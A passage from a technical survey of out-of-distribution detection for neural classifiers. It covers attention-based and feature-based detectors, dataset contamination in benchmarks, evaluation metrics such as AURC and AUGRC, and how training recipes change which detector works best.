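As a remedy, Moriai and colleagues add a state for unfamiliar inputs. At each step, the network computes Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ · v) and applies the usual attention step if the sum is at least a constant γ. Otherwise it sets the state to zero. At zero every exponential equals 1, so the sum equals the number of patterns, and the state stays at zero if γ is larger than that number. In the example, the sums are about 404 for (2, 0) and 25 for (1, 0.5). With γ = 30, the network applies the attention step to the first input and sets the second to zero.

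Their detector, RecLag, also fits the patterns to the training features instead of copying or averaging them. With the ResNet-18, it reduced the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 7.4% to 5.9%. On CIFAR-100, the average fell only from 35.6% to 35.3%, a change much smaller than the standard deviation of 1.9 points between runs. Moriai and colleagues ran these benchmarks without simulating the network's steps, so the improvement must come from how RecLag fits and uses its patterns. The new state for unfamiliar inputs contributed only a threshold on the starting score.

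Hopfield Boosting, from Hofmann and colleagues, also uses the Hopfield energy but is not post-hoc. It trains the network with a large set of outlier images and uses the energy to select those closest to the familiar data. Its FPR95 of 36.6% on ImageNet therefore depends on both this training and the score.

### Pooling tokens with learned queries

A text transformer produces one vector per token, and a detector must reduce these vectors to a single score. A common method averages the vectors and computes the Mahalanobis distance of the average. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) argues that averaging can hide evidence that an input is out-of-distribution.

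Suppose a passage has ten tokens. Nine have a deviation of 0 from the training data and one has a deviation of 10, so the average is only 1. Attention pooling instead weights each token by its similarity to a query. If the similarity is 0 for the nine ordinary tokens and 5 for the odd one, the odd token's weight is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9), or 0.94. The pooled deviation is then 9.4.

AP-OOD learns a set of queries wⱼ. For each query, it pools the tokens zₛ of the input:

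z̄ⱼ = Σₛ aₛzₛ, where aₛ = exp(β wⱼ · zₛ) / Σₜ exp(β wⱼ · zₜ)

It pools the tokens of the whole training set in the same way to get a reference vector μⱼ, and measures how far the input is from the reference along the direction of the query:

S(x) = −Σⱼ (wⱼ · z̄ⱼ − wⱼ · μⱼ)²

The published score also includes a term that depends only on the queries and so does not change the ranking of inputs. If β is 0, all tokens get equal weight. With as many queries as feature dimensions, the formula can then reproduce the Mahalanobis distance of the token average.

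AP-OOD learns the queries by minimising the average squared distance of the training texts. Setting every query to zero would make this distance zero, so the objective also rewards longer queries. The transformer stays frozen. In the main experiments, training used 100,000 familiar texts and 1,000 steps.

The ten-token example leaves one thing unexplained. If training uses only familiar text, why would a query match an odd token? It doesn't have to, because the absence of an expected token can be informative too. A case based on Hofmann and colleagues' own demonstration shows how. Suppose familiar passages have one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while unfamiliar passages have tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The average is (0, 0) in both cases, so averaging cannot separate them. Now take a query at (1, 1) with β = 1:

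- In a familiar passage, the similarities are 2 and −2, so the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and the pooled similarity is 1.93.
- In an unfamiliar passage, both similarities are 0, so the pooled similarity is also 0.

The reference value from the training set is also 1.93, so the squared distance is 0 for the familiar passage and about 3.7 for the unfamiliar one.

The main tests used an English-to-French translator and a summariser trained on XSUM, a collection of news articles. According to the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, AP-OOD cut FPR95 from 27.77% to 5.91% for summarisation, but only from 75.19% to 68.13% for translation. The averages in another version's tables are slightly different, falling from 27.84% to 4.67% for summarisation and from 77.08% to 70.37% for translation.

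The summarisation gain was largest on the hardest dataset, news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. These resemble the BBC articles in XSUM more than forum posts or chat conversations do. FPR95 on them was 92.2% for Mahalanobis distance, 74.2% for the best earlier method and 12.9% for AP-OOD.

Translation remained difficult for every detector. With features from the translator's output side, AP-OOD accepted 94% of one set of news sentences at the FPR95 threshold. On legal texts, its AUROC was 0.574, lower than the 0.642 for Mahalanobis distance. Better token pooling cannot help much if the token features differ little between familiar and unfamiliar text.

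These results come from summarisers and translators, so they do not directly show how AP-OOD would perform on a classifier. In a more relevant audio experiment, Hofmann and colleagues trained a small transformer to recognise seven types of machine from their sounds and used eight other types as OOD. AP-OOD had an FPR95 of 22.4%, compared with 36.4% for maximum softmax probability. They did not test AP-OOD on a standard image classifier.

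AP-OOD can also use outlier examples. In the summarisation experiment, its AUROC rose as the number of outlier texts increased. However, its results with outliers are not comparable with those of a detector that uses only familiar data.

### Switching off attention heads

Each transformer layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Attention Head Masking for Multimodal Document Classification* (Constantinou, Ioannides and colleagues, 2024) switches off some of these heads before computing a feature-based score. Multiplying a head's attention weights by zero stops it from passing on information without changing the network's learned weights.

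Their procedure searches for useful combinations:

1. Switch off a random selection of heads.
2. Run familiar training documents and held-out familiar documents through the masked network.
3. Measure how similar each held-out document is to its nearest training documents.
4. Repeat with other random selections, and keep the combinations with the highest average similarity.
5. For a new document, average the features from all the combinations kept, and compute Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance.

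The classifier is LayoutLMv3, a transformer that uses both the text and the appearance of a page. The search needs no unfamiliar documents, but it can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of attention heads, because a network with twelve layers of twelve heads has 2¹⁴⁴ of them. Scoring a new document also takes one pass through the network for each combination kept.

The search criterion only rewards similarity between familiar documents, so a mask could score well by erasing most of the differences between all documents, which would make unfamiliar documents look like familiar ones. Limiting how many heads the mask can turn off at once reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

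Constantinou and colleagues tested the method on two collections of documents, each with ten classes. In some tests they used one left-out class as the OOD data, and in others they used the whole of the other collection. The table shows results for Mahalanobis distance, averaged over five training runs.

| Familiar documents | Unfamiliar documents | AUROC without and with masking | FPR95 without and with masking |
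|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned tobacco-industry papers | Advertisements | 0.976, 0.985 | 15.5%, 7.1% |
| Scanned tobacco-industry papers | Financial documents | 0.996, 0.997 | 1.0%, 0.6% |
| Financial documents | Résumés | 0.977, 0.978 | 12.2%, 9.9% |
| Financial documents | Scanned tobacco-industry papers | 0.898, 0.892 | 54.1%, 52.2% |

Only the advertisements show a clear benefit. The improvement on résumés is small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was about 9 or 10 percentage points in FPR95. In the last row AUROC fell slightly, and it also fell for nearest-neighbour distance, from 0.891 to 0.885. Constantinou and colleagues nevertheless write that masking consistently improved the results. They tested one network on one kind of data, so it is unclear whether the method would help an image classifier.

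### Reading the class token and the layers before it

Some detectors use the output of a transformer's attention but not the attention weights. For a vision transformer, they usually take the class token as input.

Oh, Shin and Kim break the class token down into simpler parts using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct its input from a few active units. For ViT-B/16, the autoencoder expands the 768 numbers of the class token into 7,680 units but keeps only the 128 strongest active for each image. The vision transformer stays frozen. Training the autoencoder on the ImageNet training images took about 17 minutes on a single graphics card.

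Each class turned out to have its own set of strongly active units, with little overlap between classes. Unfamiliar images activated many of the same units as the class they were mistaken for, but more weakly and more evenly. The detector takes the most important units for the predicted class, rescales their activations to sum to one, and compares the resulting profile P with the class's average profile Q:

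S(x) = −Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

Suppose the average profile is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). A familiar image with the profile (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) scores −0.006, while an unfamiliar image with the flatter profile (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) scores −0.23. Rescaling removes overall strength, so the score depends only on the profile's shape and does not reflect that unfamiliar images were also weaker overall.

On ViT-B/16, this detector had the lowest average FPR95 (41.0%) in the main comparison, which did not include Mahalanobis++. Relative Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 43.4% but a slightly higher AUROC (0.876 compared with 0.873). Oh and colleagues chose the number of active units and the length of the profile partly by testing different values, which may account for some of the small lead. On a Swin Transformer, the detector had a lower FPR95 than relative Mahalanobis distance on far-OOD images (27.0% compared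 with 29.3%) but a higher one on near-OOD images (68.5% compared with 66.3%).

Another approach records how an image's features change from layer to layer. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, compute the average features of each class at every layer, which gives the class's typical route through the network. They subtract the predicted class's route from a new image's features. A small network, trained on familiar images, then predicts the remainder at each layer from the remainder at the layer before. They scale the prediction errors by their usual size and add them up to get a surprise value D.

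Much of D may repeat what a score based on the final features already contains. The detector therefore estimates from familiar images what D should be, given the final score S₀, and uses only the difference:

S(x) = S₀(x) − 0.3 [D(x) − expected D given S₀(x)]

For example, if D is 3 and the expected value is 1, the score falls by 0.6. The weight of 0.3 is the same for every network and dataset, so it needs no tuning on OOD images.

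De la Jara and colleagues tested this on 38 frozen networks, including transformers and convolutional networks, with four training datasets. Adding the layer information to Mahalanobis++ reduced FPR95 in 131 of the 152 combinations. The average reduction was 5.6 percentage points on far-OOD images and 2.1 on near-OOD images. They attribute the smaller near-OOD gain to the network often confidently assigning a near-OOD image to a known class, so that the image follows much the same route as images from that class. With a detector that already combines several layers, the near-OOD gain was only 0.6 points.

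These results are broader than those for any attention-based method. They are evidence for using information from several layers, but they do not show that attention weights are useful.

### Attention maps as weights

A vision transformer also produces a map of its own attention. In the last layer, the class token assigns a weight to every patch, and arranging the 196 weights of a standard 224-pixel image in a 14 by 14 grid gives a rough picture of where its information comes from. A detector could compute a familiarity score s for each patch's features zᵢ and use these weights to average them:

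S(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ s(zᵢ)

Weighting patch scores by attention is appealing because objects often fill only part of an image. Suppose an unfamiliar object covers 20% of the patches, each with a score of −10, and the familiar background patches each have a score of 0. The plain average is −2. If the object receives 80% of the attention, the weighted average is −8, which is much easier to distinguish from the score of a familiar image.

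For vision transformers, the Neural Activation Prior detector described earlier uses only the size of the largest attention weight that the class token assigns and ignores which token receives it. Combining this with energy helped on ViT-B/16, but energy alone was a weak baseline in that test. The result is therefore little evidence for using attention to decide which patches should count.

### Does attention mark the object?

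Weighting patches by attention makes sense only if attention is high on the object, but several studies of vision transformers find that it often is not.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, examined a known problem in which a few patch tokens develop feature vectors with extremely large norms. These artefact tokens tend to appear in plain areas, such as uniform background, and receive a large share of the class token's attention. In one network, fewer than ten units in a single layer appeared to create them. Changing these units' activations could move the artefacts to any chosen patch, and the high attention weights moved with them. In such cases, the attention map reflects where the artefacts are, not what the picture shows.

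Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, measured how attention is distributed in DINOv2-L, a large vision transformer trained without labels, using 100 photographs with outlined objects. In the last layer, 41.5% of the class token's attention went to patches containing any part of an object, 28.6% to artefact patches in the background and 22.1% to other background patches. They defined artefacts as background patches that received more attention than any object patch, so the artefacts' share is high partly by definition. The background's combined share, about 51%, does not depend on that definition.

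Attention weighting could still be better than a plain average on such a network. If an object covers 20% of the patches and receives 41.5% of the attention, weighting roughly doubles its influence on the score. If it covers half of the patches and receives the same share of attention, weighting reduces its influence.

A related measure gives a similar result for classifiers trained with labels. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, scored each patch by the cosine similarity between its final features and the class token. Like an attention weight, this score indicates which patches best match the network's summary of the image. The highest-scoring patch fell inside a box drawn around the object in 42.7% of ImageNet images for a vision transformer, compared with 68.4% for a ResNet, where the pooled features took the place of the class token.

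Shi and colleagues also measured classification accuracy after removing patches from the input images. With a ViT-B/16, they could remove more than half of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring ones (those most similar to the class token), without reducing accuracy, and accuracy sometimes rose slightly. When they removed the lowest-scoring patches first, accuracy fell by up to 60% with 70% of the patches gone.

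However, these background tokens contain information about the whole image, because attention between patches and the class token lets that information reach even a token whose own patch shows only sky or wall. Jiang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of an artefact token alone. In DINOv2-L, this classifier reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 85.6% for the class token and 73.3% for a patch in the centre of the image.

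The effect on a detector depends on how it uses the attention map. If it uses the map to crop the image or select pixels, it may keep the background and discard the object. It could then miss a new animal in a familiar forest or raise a false alarm for a known animal in an unusual place. If it uses the map to weight the final token features, it may still get information about the object, because the artefact tokens contain some. The score would then be closer to one computed from the class token than to one based on the object's details, and it might add little to existing scores.

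The artefacts can be reduced in a trained network. Jiang and colleagues add an empty token at test time and move the long vectors into it, which leaves ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged. Setting the responsible units to zero instead reduced one network's accuracy by about 20%, so the information must be kept somewhere. Ma and colleagues block the patches from drawing on the class token. This reduced the attention on artefact patches from 28.6% to 11.5%, but the object's share rose only from 41.5% to 45.0% because ordinary background patches gained more.

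These three studies test classification, object location and similar tasks, so they do not establish how the artefacts affect OOD detection. A direct test would run one patch-weighting detector with the original attention weights, with equal weights, and with the weights after moving the artefacts to an extra token. If equal weights worked just as well as the original ones, the attention map would not be the source of any gain. If moving the artefacts improved detection, especially for new objects against familiar backgrounds, that would support the idea that misplaced attention was the problem.

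## Testing a detector fairly

Published comparisons often disagree about which detector is best, and part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Zhang and colleagues looked at more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of OOD datasets. A fair test settles the following points before anyone sees the results:

1. Fix the ID dataset and the classifier, and set aside ID images that the classifier has never seen.
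2. Pick several OOD datasets that share no classes with the ID dataset.
3. Group them as near-OOD or far-OOD.
4. Choose the detector's settings on separate images.
5. Run the detector on the test images and report AUROC and FPR95 for each OOD dataset.

### OpenOOD v1.5 as a worked protocol

OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, covers about 40 methods, roughly half of them post-hoc. It has four ID datasets, including ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet that needs less computing power.

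| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | OOD images for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes | 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 held-out classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | The same four | The same 1,000 |
| ImageNet-200 and full ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 held-out OpenImage-O images |

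For full ImageNet, the benchmark uses networks that anyone can download and splits ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into 45,000 for testing and 5,000 for choosing settings. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 scene photographs whose content overlapped with the training classes. The software tries each detector's possible settings and keeps those with the best AUROC on the images reserved for choosing settings before running the test.

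The results on the three smaller datasets come from three training runs per classifier and include the spread across runs. On CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis distance had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.842 with a standard deviation of 0.024, so another detector that beat it by 0.01 in a single run might have done so by chance. The standard deviation for k-NN was only 0.002. The full ImageNet results come from one training run and have no error bars.

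The main finding was that no method was best on every dataset. On near-OOD images, k-NN was the best post-hoc detector for CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.906, but reached only 0.711 on ImageNet. ASH was the best on ImageNet, at 0.782, and one of the worst on CIFAR-10, at 0.753. Retraining the classifier helped on CIFAR but generally not on ImageNet. The classifier's training images also mattered. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of distorted copies of each image, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 0.782 to 0.822, a bigger gain than switching from maximum softmax probability to ASH on the original network.

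The near and far groups for ImageNet are somewhat circular, because they depend on detectors' own results. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier instead measure how far each OOD dataset lies from the ID dataset in the feature space of CLIP, a network trained on captioned images. They then use a clustering algorithm to form near, mid and far groups. Images of house numbers fall in the mid group for a CIFAR classifier and in the far group for a TinyImageNet classifier.

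### Familiar objects in OOD images

The second step, picking OOD datasets with no shared classes, is much harder than it sounds when the classifier knows a thousand classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet and counted those that showed an ImageNet class:

| OOD test set | Images showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
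| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% |

Some of these images have a label that is an ImageNet class under another name, such as "hayfield" for "hay". Others are labelled for something else but contain an object from an ImageNet class. For example, many pictures labelled "striped" in Textures show a zebra.

Two of the more contaminated sets, SSB-hard and Textures, are in OpenOOD v1.5. Suppose a detector rejects every truly unfamiliar image in SSB-hard and treats the other 41.6% like ordinary ID images. It accepts 95% of those, so its measured FPR95 is 39.5%. Its AUROC is 0.584 × 1 + 0.416 × 0.5, or 0.79. A detector with no real faults would therefore look mediocre. (The benchmark's version has 980 classes instead of 1,000, so its exact rate may differ a little.)

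Contamination also penalises better networks more. In one example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a vision transformer correctly recognised oranges behind a flying fox, and the test counted its confidence as an error. A ResNet-50 mistook the scene for a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, which the test counted as a correct rejection. Removing the contaminated images from Species lowered the transformer's FPR95 by 25.6 percentage points for maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 for Mahalanobis distance, so contamination had also hidden part of the difference between the two detectors.

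To fix this, the three researchers built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a test set of 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked every image themselves, with a vision transformer's top five guesses shown beside it to remind them of ImageNet's thousand classes, and dropped any they were unsure about. They also released 2,715 cleaned images from eleven older test sets.

The opposite mistake is to leave the class that is meant to be unfamiliar in the training data. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) describes a test that used memos as the OOD class, although the document classifier had been trained on memos. A detector based on switching off attention heads had an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance (0.5). After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the classifier, the same detector reached 0.911.

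Balachandran also proposes a check that needs no retraining. It fits a linear classifier to separate the ID and OOD features, using the true labels. If this classifier separates them almost perfectly while the best ordinary detector scores below 0.65, the OOD class has probably leaked into the training data. In controlled trials, the check caught 18 of 20 leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. Among 24 standard dataset pairs, it flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of that pair. This leak is therefore mostly a danger for people who build their own test by relabelling classes.

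### New classes or just different pictures?

An OOD dataset usually comes from a different source than the ID dataset, so its photographs may differ in framing, resolution or style as well as in content. A detector that reacts to those differences gets credit for finding new classes. To avoid this, *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) takes 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet's thousand classes also come from, so its images went through the same collection process as ImageNet's.

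They first excluded every class above or below an ImageNet class in the label hierarchy, because one includes the other, as "frozen dessert" includes ice cream. They also excluded all organisms, whose labels overlap in ways the hierarchy doesn't record. "Herbivore", for example, includes cattle but isn't listed above them. Then they spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand, to avoid pairs such as viola and violin that people can hardly tell apart in a photograph.

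The table shows the AUROC of several detectors on this dataset and on OpenImage-O, averaged over 13 convolutional networks.

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 |

ASH-B's 5.5-point lead over maximum softmax probability became a small deficit on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the nine detectors in the study beat that baseline by more than 0.9 points.

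The two test sets also contain different classes, so the comparison doesn't prove that picture style caused the lost gains, but other experiments by Yang and colleagues support that explanation. When they zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence. However, ReAct had scored the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, and after the zoom this fell to 61%. They also ran detectors on networks with random weights, which have learned no classes. The detectors still tended to flag blurred images and accept noisy ones, but their performance on ImageNet-OOD was close to chance.

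ImageNet-OOD excludes all organisms, so it can't test whether a detector flags a new species of bird. NINCO includes many animals and plants, which partly fills this gap. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* lists both datasets among its test sets. The ImageNet-OOD study also used each detector's published settings on all 13 networks, which may be why ReAct reached only 0.634.

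### Settings chosen with images nobody has

OpenOOD v1.5 keeps its OOD validation images separate from the test images, but someone deploying a detector would have no images like the validation ones. ODIN's original tuning had the same problem.

In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several detectors on different OOD sets from the benchmark. FPR95 on the same test data varied so much that the ranking of the detectors could change. A published ranking may therefore depend partly on which images the researchers happened to use for tuning.

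Their alternative uses only the classifier's training data:

1. Leave out a few classes at random and train a copy of the classifier on the rest.
2. Repeat this with other random choices.
3. Search for the detector settings that best separate the left-out classes from the others, on average over all the copies.
4. Use those settings with the original classifier.

Mondal and colleagues report that tuning on left-out classes consistently beat tuning on random noise or slightly perturbed ID images for detectors with many settings, and did about as well for detectors with few. It takes a lot of compute because it needs the full training set and several training runs. The left-out classes are also near-OOD by construction. Mondal and colleagues expect settings that work on these hard cases to work on easy ones too, but the ActSub experiments described earlier showed that a change can help with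 near-OOD images and hurt with far-OOD ones.

Tuning a detector on noise images still requires choosing how strong the noise should be, and Mondal and colleagues found that results varied considerably with that choice. A detector with nothing to tune avoids this problem.

### What an average hides

Suppose a detector has an FPR95 of 5% on four datasets and 80% on a fifth. Its average is 20%, the same as a detector with 20% on all five. Someone whose unfamiliar inputs resemble the fifth dataset would have good reason to prefer the second detector.

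Bitterwolf and colleagues found that ViM, used with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, was among the better detectors on NINCO and rejected every plain black image, yet accepted every plain white one. A camera fault could easily produce such an image. They therefore recommend leaving simple synthetic images out of the average and instead counting how many of these tests a detector fails by accepting more than 10% of the images. For real photographs, they suggest publishing the result for each OOD class.

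Results by class also show which classes account for an improved average. On the same transformer, maximum logit had a lower mean FPR95 than maximum softmax probability, but the gain came from classes that were already fairly easy. The two methods performed about equally on the hardest classes.

### The full-spectrum test

In the standard test, a detector must accept clean ID photographs and reject images of new classes. In the full-spectrum test, it must also accept images of familiar classes in changed conditions. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues add three datasets to the ID side. ImageNet-C contains blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged photographs, ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-V2 is a fresh sample of ordinary photographs. The OOD datasets stay the same.

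Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. The table shows three of these methods on a ResNet-50. SHE compares features with the class average, and GradNorm uses gradients.

| Score | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.760 | 0.608 | 0.852 | 0.723 |
| SHE | 0.738 | 0.612 | 0.909 | 0.830 |
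| GradNorm | 0.730 | 0.627 | 0.903 | 0.835 |

MOS, a retrained classifier that sorts images into broad groups before choosing a class, had the smallest near-OOD drop, from 0.729 to 0.662. When Yang and colleagues put only changed images on the ID side, energy's AUROC for telling ImageNet-R from ImageNet-OOD was only 0.389, so it usually rated a photograph of a new class as more familiar than a rendition of a known one. Maximum softmax probability made this error less often, with an AUROC of 0.480.

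Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector should accept a blurred dog, because a person would still call it a dog. But the classifier often mislabels such images. Its accuracy fell from 76.2% on the standard ID images to 54.4% on the full-spectrum ones, so it mislabeled nearly half of the images that the detector is supposed to accept. If the detector is meant to prevent wrong labels, it is right to flag many of those images.

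### Counting wrong labels too

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that most papers justify OOD detection as a way to catch a classifier's errors, but the standard test rewards detectors for accepting every ID input, including misclassified ones. Jaeger and colleagues would count any wrong label as a failure, whether the input belongs to a known class or a new one.

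The change can reverse a ranking. Take two familiar images with correct labels (C), one familiar image with a wrong label (W) and one image of a new class (N), and let two detectors rank them from most to least familiar:

| | Ranking | AUROC, ID against OOD | AUROC, correct against wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | C, W, C, N | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Detector B | C, C, N, W | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Detector A is perfect at finding the new class. Detector B is perfect at finding labels that nobody should trust.

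Yang and colleagues observed the same effect with real detectors. Against ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit beat maximum softmax probability by 0.7 points at separating ID from OOD images, but lost by 2.8 points at separating correct labels from wrong ones. When they split the images up, the two scores ranked images from the new classes almost identically. Maximum logit led because it ranked misclassified ImageNet images higher.

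In risk-coverage measures, coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted inputs that get a wrong label. Coverage rises from 0 to 1 as the threshold falls. The AURC is the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage, and lower is better. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the AURC because it also reflects the classifier's accuracy, which matters when a method changes the classifier.

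Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found that AURC gives too much weight to a few confident mistakes. At low coverage, the system accepts only a few inputs, so a single error raises the risk sharply. With 20 inputs, moving an error from first to second place in the confidence ranking reduces its contribution to AURC by 28%. Some of the most confident errors in their CIFAR-10 example were on test images with ambiguous or wrong labels.

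Their replacement, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by all inputs instead of by the accepted ones. The same move from first to second place then reduces the contribution by only about 5%. AUGRC is the average rate of undetected errors over all levels of coverage, and it has a simple formula:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

Here a is the share of inputs the classifier labels correctly, and AUROC_f is the probability that a correctly labelled input scores higher than a wrongly labelled one. A system with an a of 0.80 and an AUROC_f of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.036, while a second system with 0.85 for both has an AUGRC of 0.030. The second system lets through fewer errors although its detector is worse. Using AUGRC instead of AURC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets.

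Post-hoc detectors leave the classifier unchanged, so a is the same for all of them on a fixed test set, and the formula implies that AUGRC ranks them exactly as AUROC_f does. If this ranking differs from the one given by ordinary AUROC, the difference comes from treating misclassified ID inputs as failures. AUGRC values also depend on how many OOD images the test set contains, since each one counts as an error, so values from test sets with different mixtures of ID and OOD images aren't comparable.

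Jaeger and colleagues compared methods on ordinary test images, damaged images, unseen subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. No method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across that range. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, maximum softmax probability had an AURC of 0.070 on ordinary test images, against 0.088 for maximum logit (lower is better). With TinyImageNet as the new classes, maximum logit did better, with 0.270 against 0.321.

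The ordinary AUROC is still suitable for someone who wants to collect examples of new classes, because a misclassified image of a known class, such as a dog, is no use to them. For that purpose, Jaeger and colleagues suggest leaving misclassified ID images out of the test, so that accepting them neither raises nor lowers a detector's score. Krumpl and colleagues keep them but report AUROC separately for correctly and wrongly classified ID images.

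Rounding can make even the baseline unfairly weak. A very confident network produces many probabilities that round to exactly 1 at limited numerical precision, so the detector can no longer rank them. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues raised the AUROC_f of maximum softmax probability from 0.859 to 0.949 just by switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers.

### Checking a claimed improvement

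- Find the datasets that produce the gain. If it comes mostly from Textures or iNaturalist, it may not carry over to NINCO or ImageNet-OOD.
- Look up which images the researchers used to choose the settings, and whether they came from the same collection as a test set.
- Compare the lead with the spread between training runs. If there was only one run, see whether the lead holds on several networks.
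- Look for the worst single dataset and for plain black or white images, not just the average.
- Check that the older methods had equally careful tuning, and that the softmax baseline used 64-bit numbers.
- See whether the detector still accepts familiar classes in blurred or restyled images.
- Decide whether the application needs to find new classes or to avoid wrong labels, and read the measure that matches.

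## Choosing a score for a given network

Published rankings of detectors often come from a single network, usually a ResNet-50 with its original training recipe, so they may not hold for other networks. Three comparisons from 2025 and 2026 help to check this by varying the training recipe, the architecture and the kind of unfamiliar image. None of them found a score that is best everywhere.

### The same architecture, trained in 56 ways

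Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture (ResNet-50) and the training images (ImageNet) fixed and varied the training. Besides the original network, they used:

- 15 networks from adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small image changes designed to fool it
- 22 with various kinds of image augmentation
- seven with contrastive or self-supervised pretraining
- ten with recent recipes for high accuracy
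- one with frozen random filters

They ran 21 detectors on every network. The OOD images were near-OOD and far-OOD photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and synthetic images.

More accurate networks tended to detect unfamiliar inputs better, but only up to the original recipe's accuracy of 76.19%. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 up to that point and −0.08 above it. Most of the less accurate networks came from adversarial training, so the positive correlation may reflect that kind of training more than accuracy itself.

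Accuracy is a poor guide to detection performance. Networks trained with AugMix, MixUp and a high-accuracy recipe called A3 all had accuracies between 77.4% and 77.7%, but their AUROCs, averaged over all detectors and test sets, were 0.897, 0.841 and 0.791. The most accurate network, trained with a recipe called TorchVision 2, reached 80.92% accuracy but an AUROC of only 0.743. Calibration error, the gap between a network's confidence and its actual accuracy, was also only weakly correlated with detection performance (−0.17).

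In an analysis of variance of AUROC scores, the category of OOD image accounted for 34% of the variance, the pairing of network and detector for 21%, the network alone for 10%, and the detector alone for 7%. Whether a detector suits the network therefore matters more than how good the detector is on average. Most detectors struggle with near-OOD images, which partly hides this effect. Without those images, the pairing's share rose to about a third.

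SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks, 5.2 out of 21, but both SCALE and ReAct did much worse on the more accurate networks. Both did best or nearly best on the original network, the kind researchers usually use to develop such methods. Krumpl and colleagues retuned the detectors' settings for every network, so someone who keeps the published settings could see larger drops in performance.

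Other detectors were more stable. GRAM, from 2020, compares correlations between feature maps in several layers with their usual range on training images. It had the second-best average rank, 6.5, and its AUROC averaged 1.7 percentage points lower than on the original network. The AUROC of fDBD, which measures how far the features are from the boundaries between classes, fell by an average of 2.2 points. GEN barely declined on the more accurate networks but did much worse on the least accurate ones.

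### Why high-accuracy recipes hurt some detectors

Krumpl and colleagues trace the decline to the features in the network's penultimate layer. MixUp trains on blends of two images and their labels, and CutMix trains on images with a patch pasted in from another image. TorchVision 2 uses both, along with other regularisation such as label smoothing, which trains the network towards less than complete certainty. All three recipes produce shorter feature vectors with less variation. TorchVision 2 also increases the share of activations near zero more than a hundredfold.

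The table shows the effect on two detectors, with iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, as the OOD data.

| Recipe | Accuracy | FPR95, maximum logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct cuts the FPR95 of maximum logit by almost half on the original network, but does worse than maximum logit on the TorchVision 2 network. ReAct depends on a particular difference between the activations for familiar and OOD images, which the newer training recipes change. Maximum logit also gets worse with these recipes, because the logits of familiar and OOD images overlap more. Distances and statistics such as GRAM's depend less on the absolute size of the activations.

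A smaller test on four ViT-B/16 networks gave similar results. Nearest-neighbour distance, relative Mahalanobis distance and GRAM still worked fairly well, while activation shaping got much worse.

### Five networks, sixteen earlier scores

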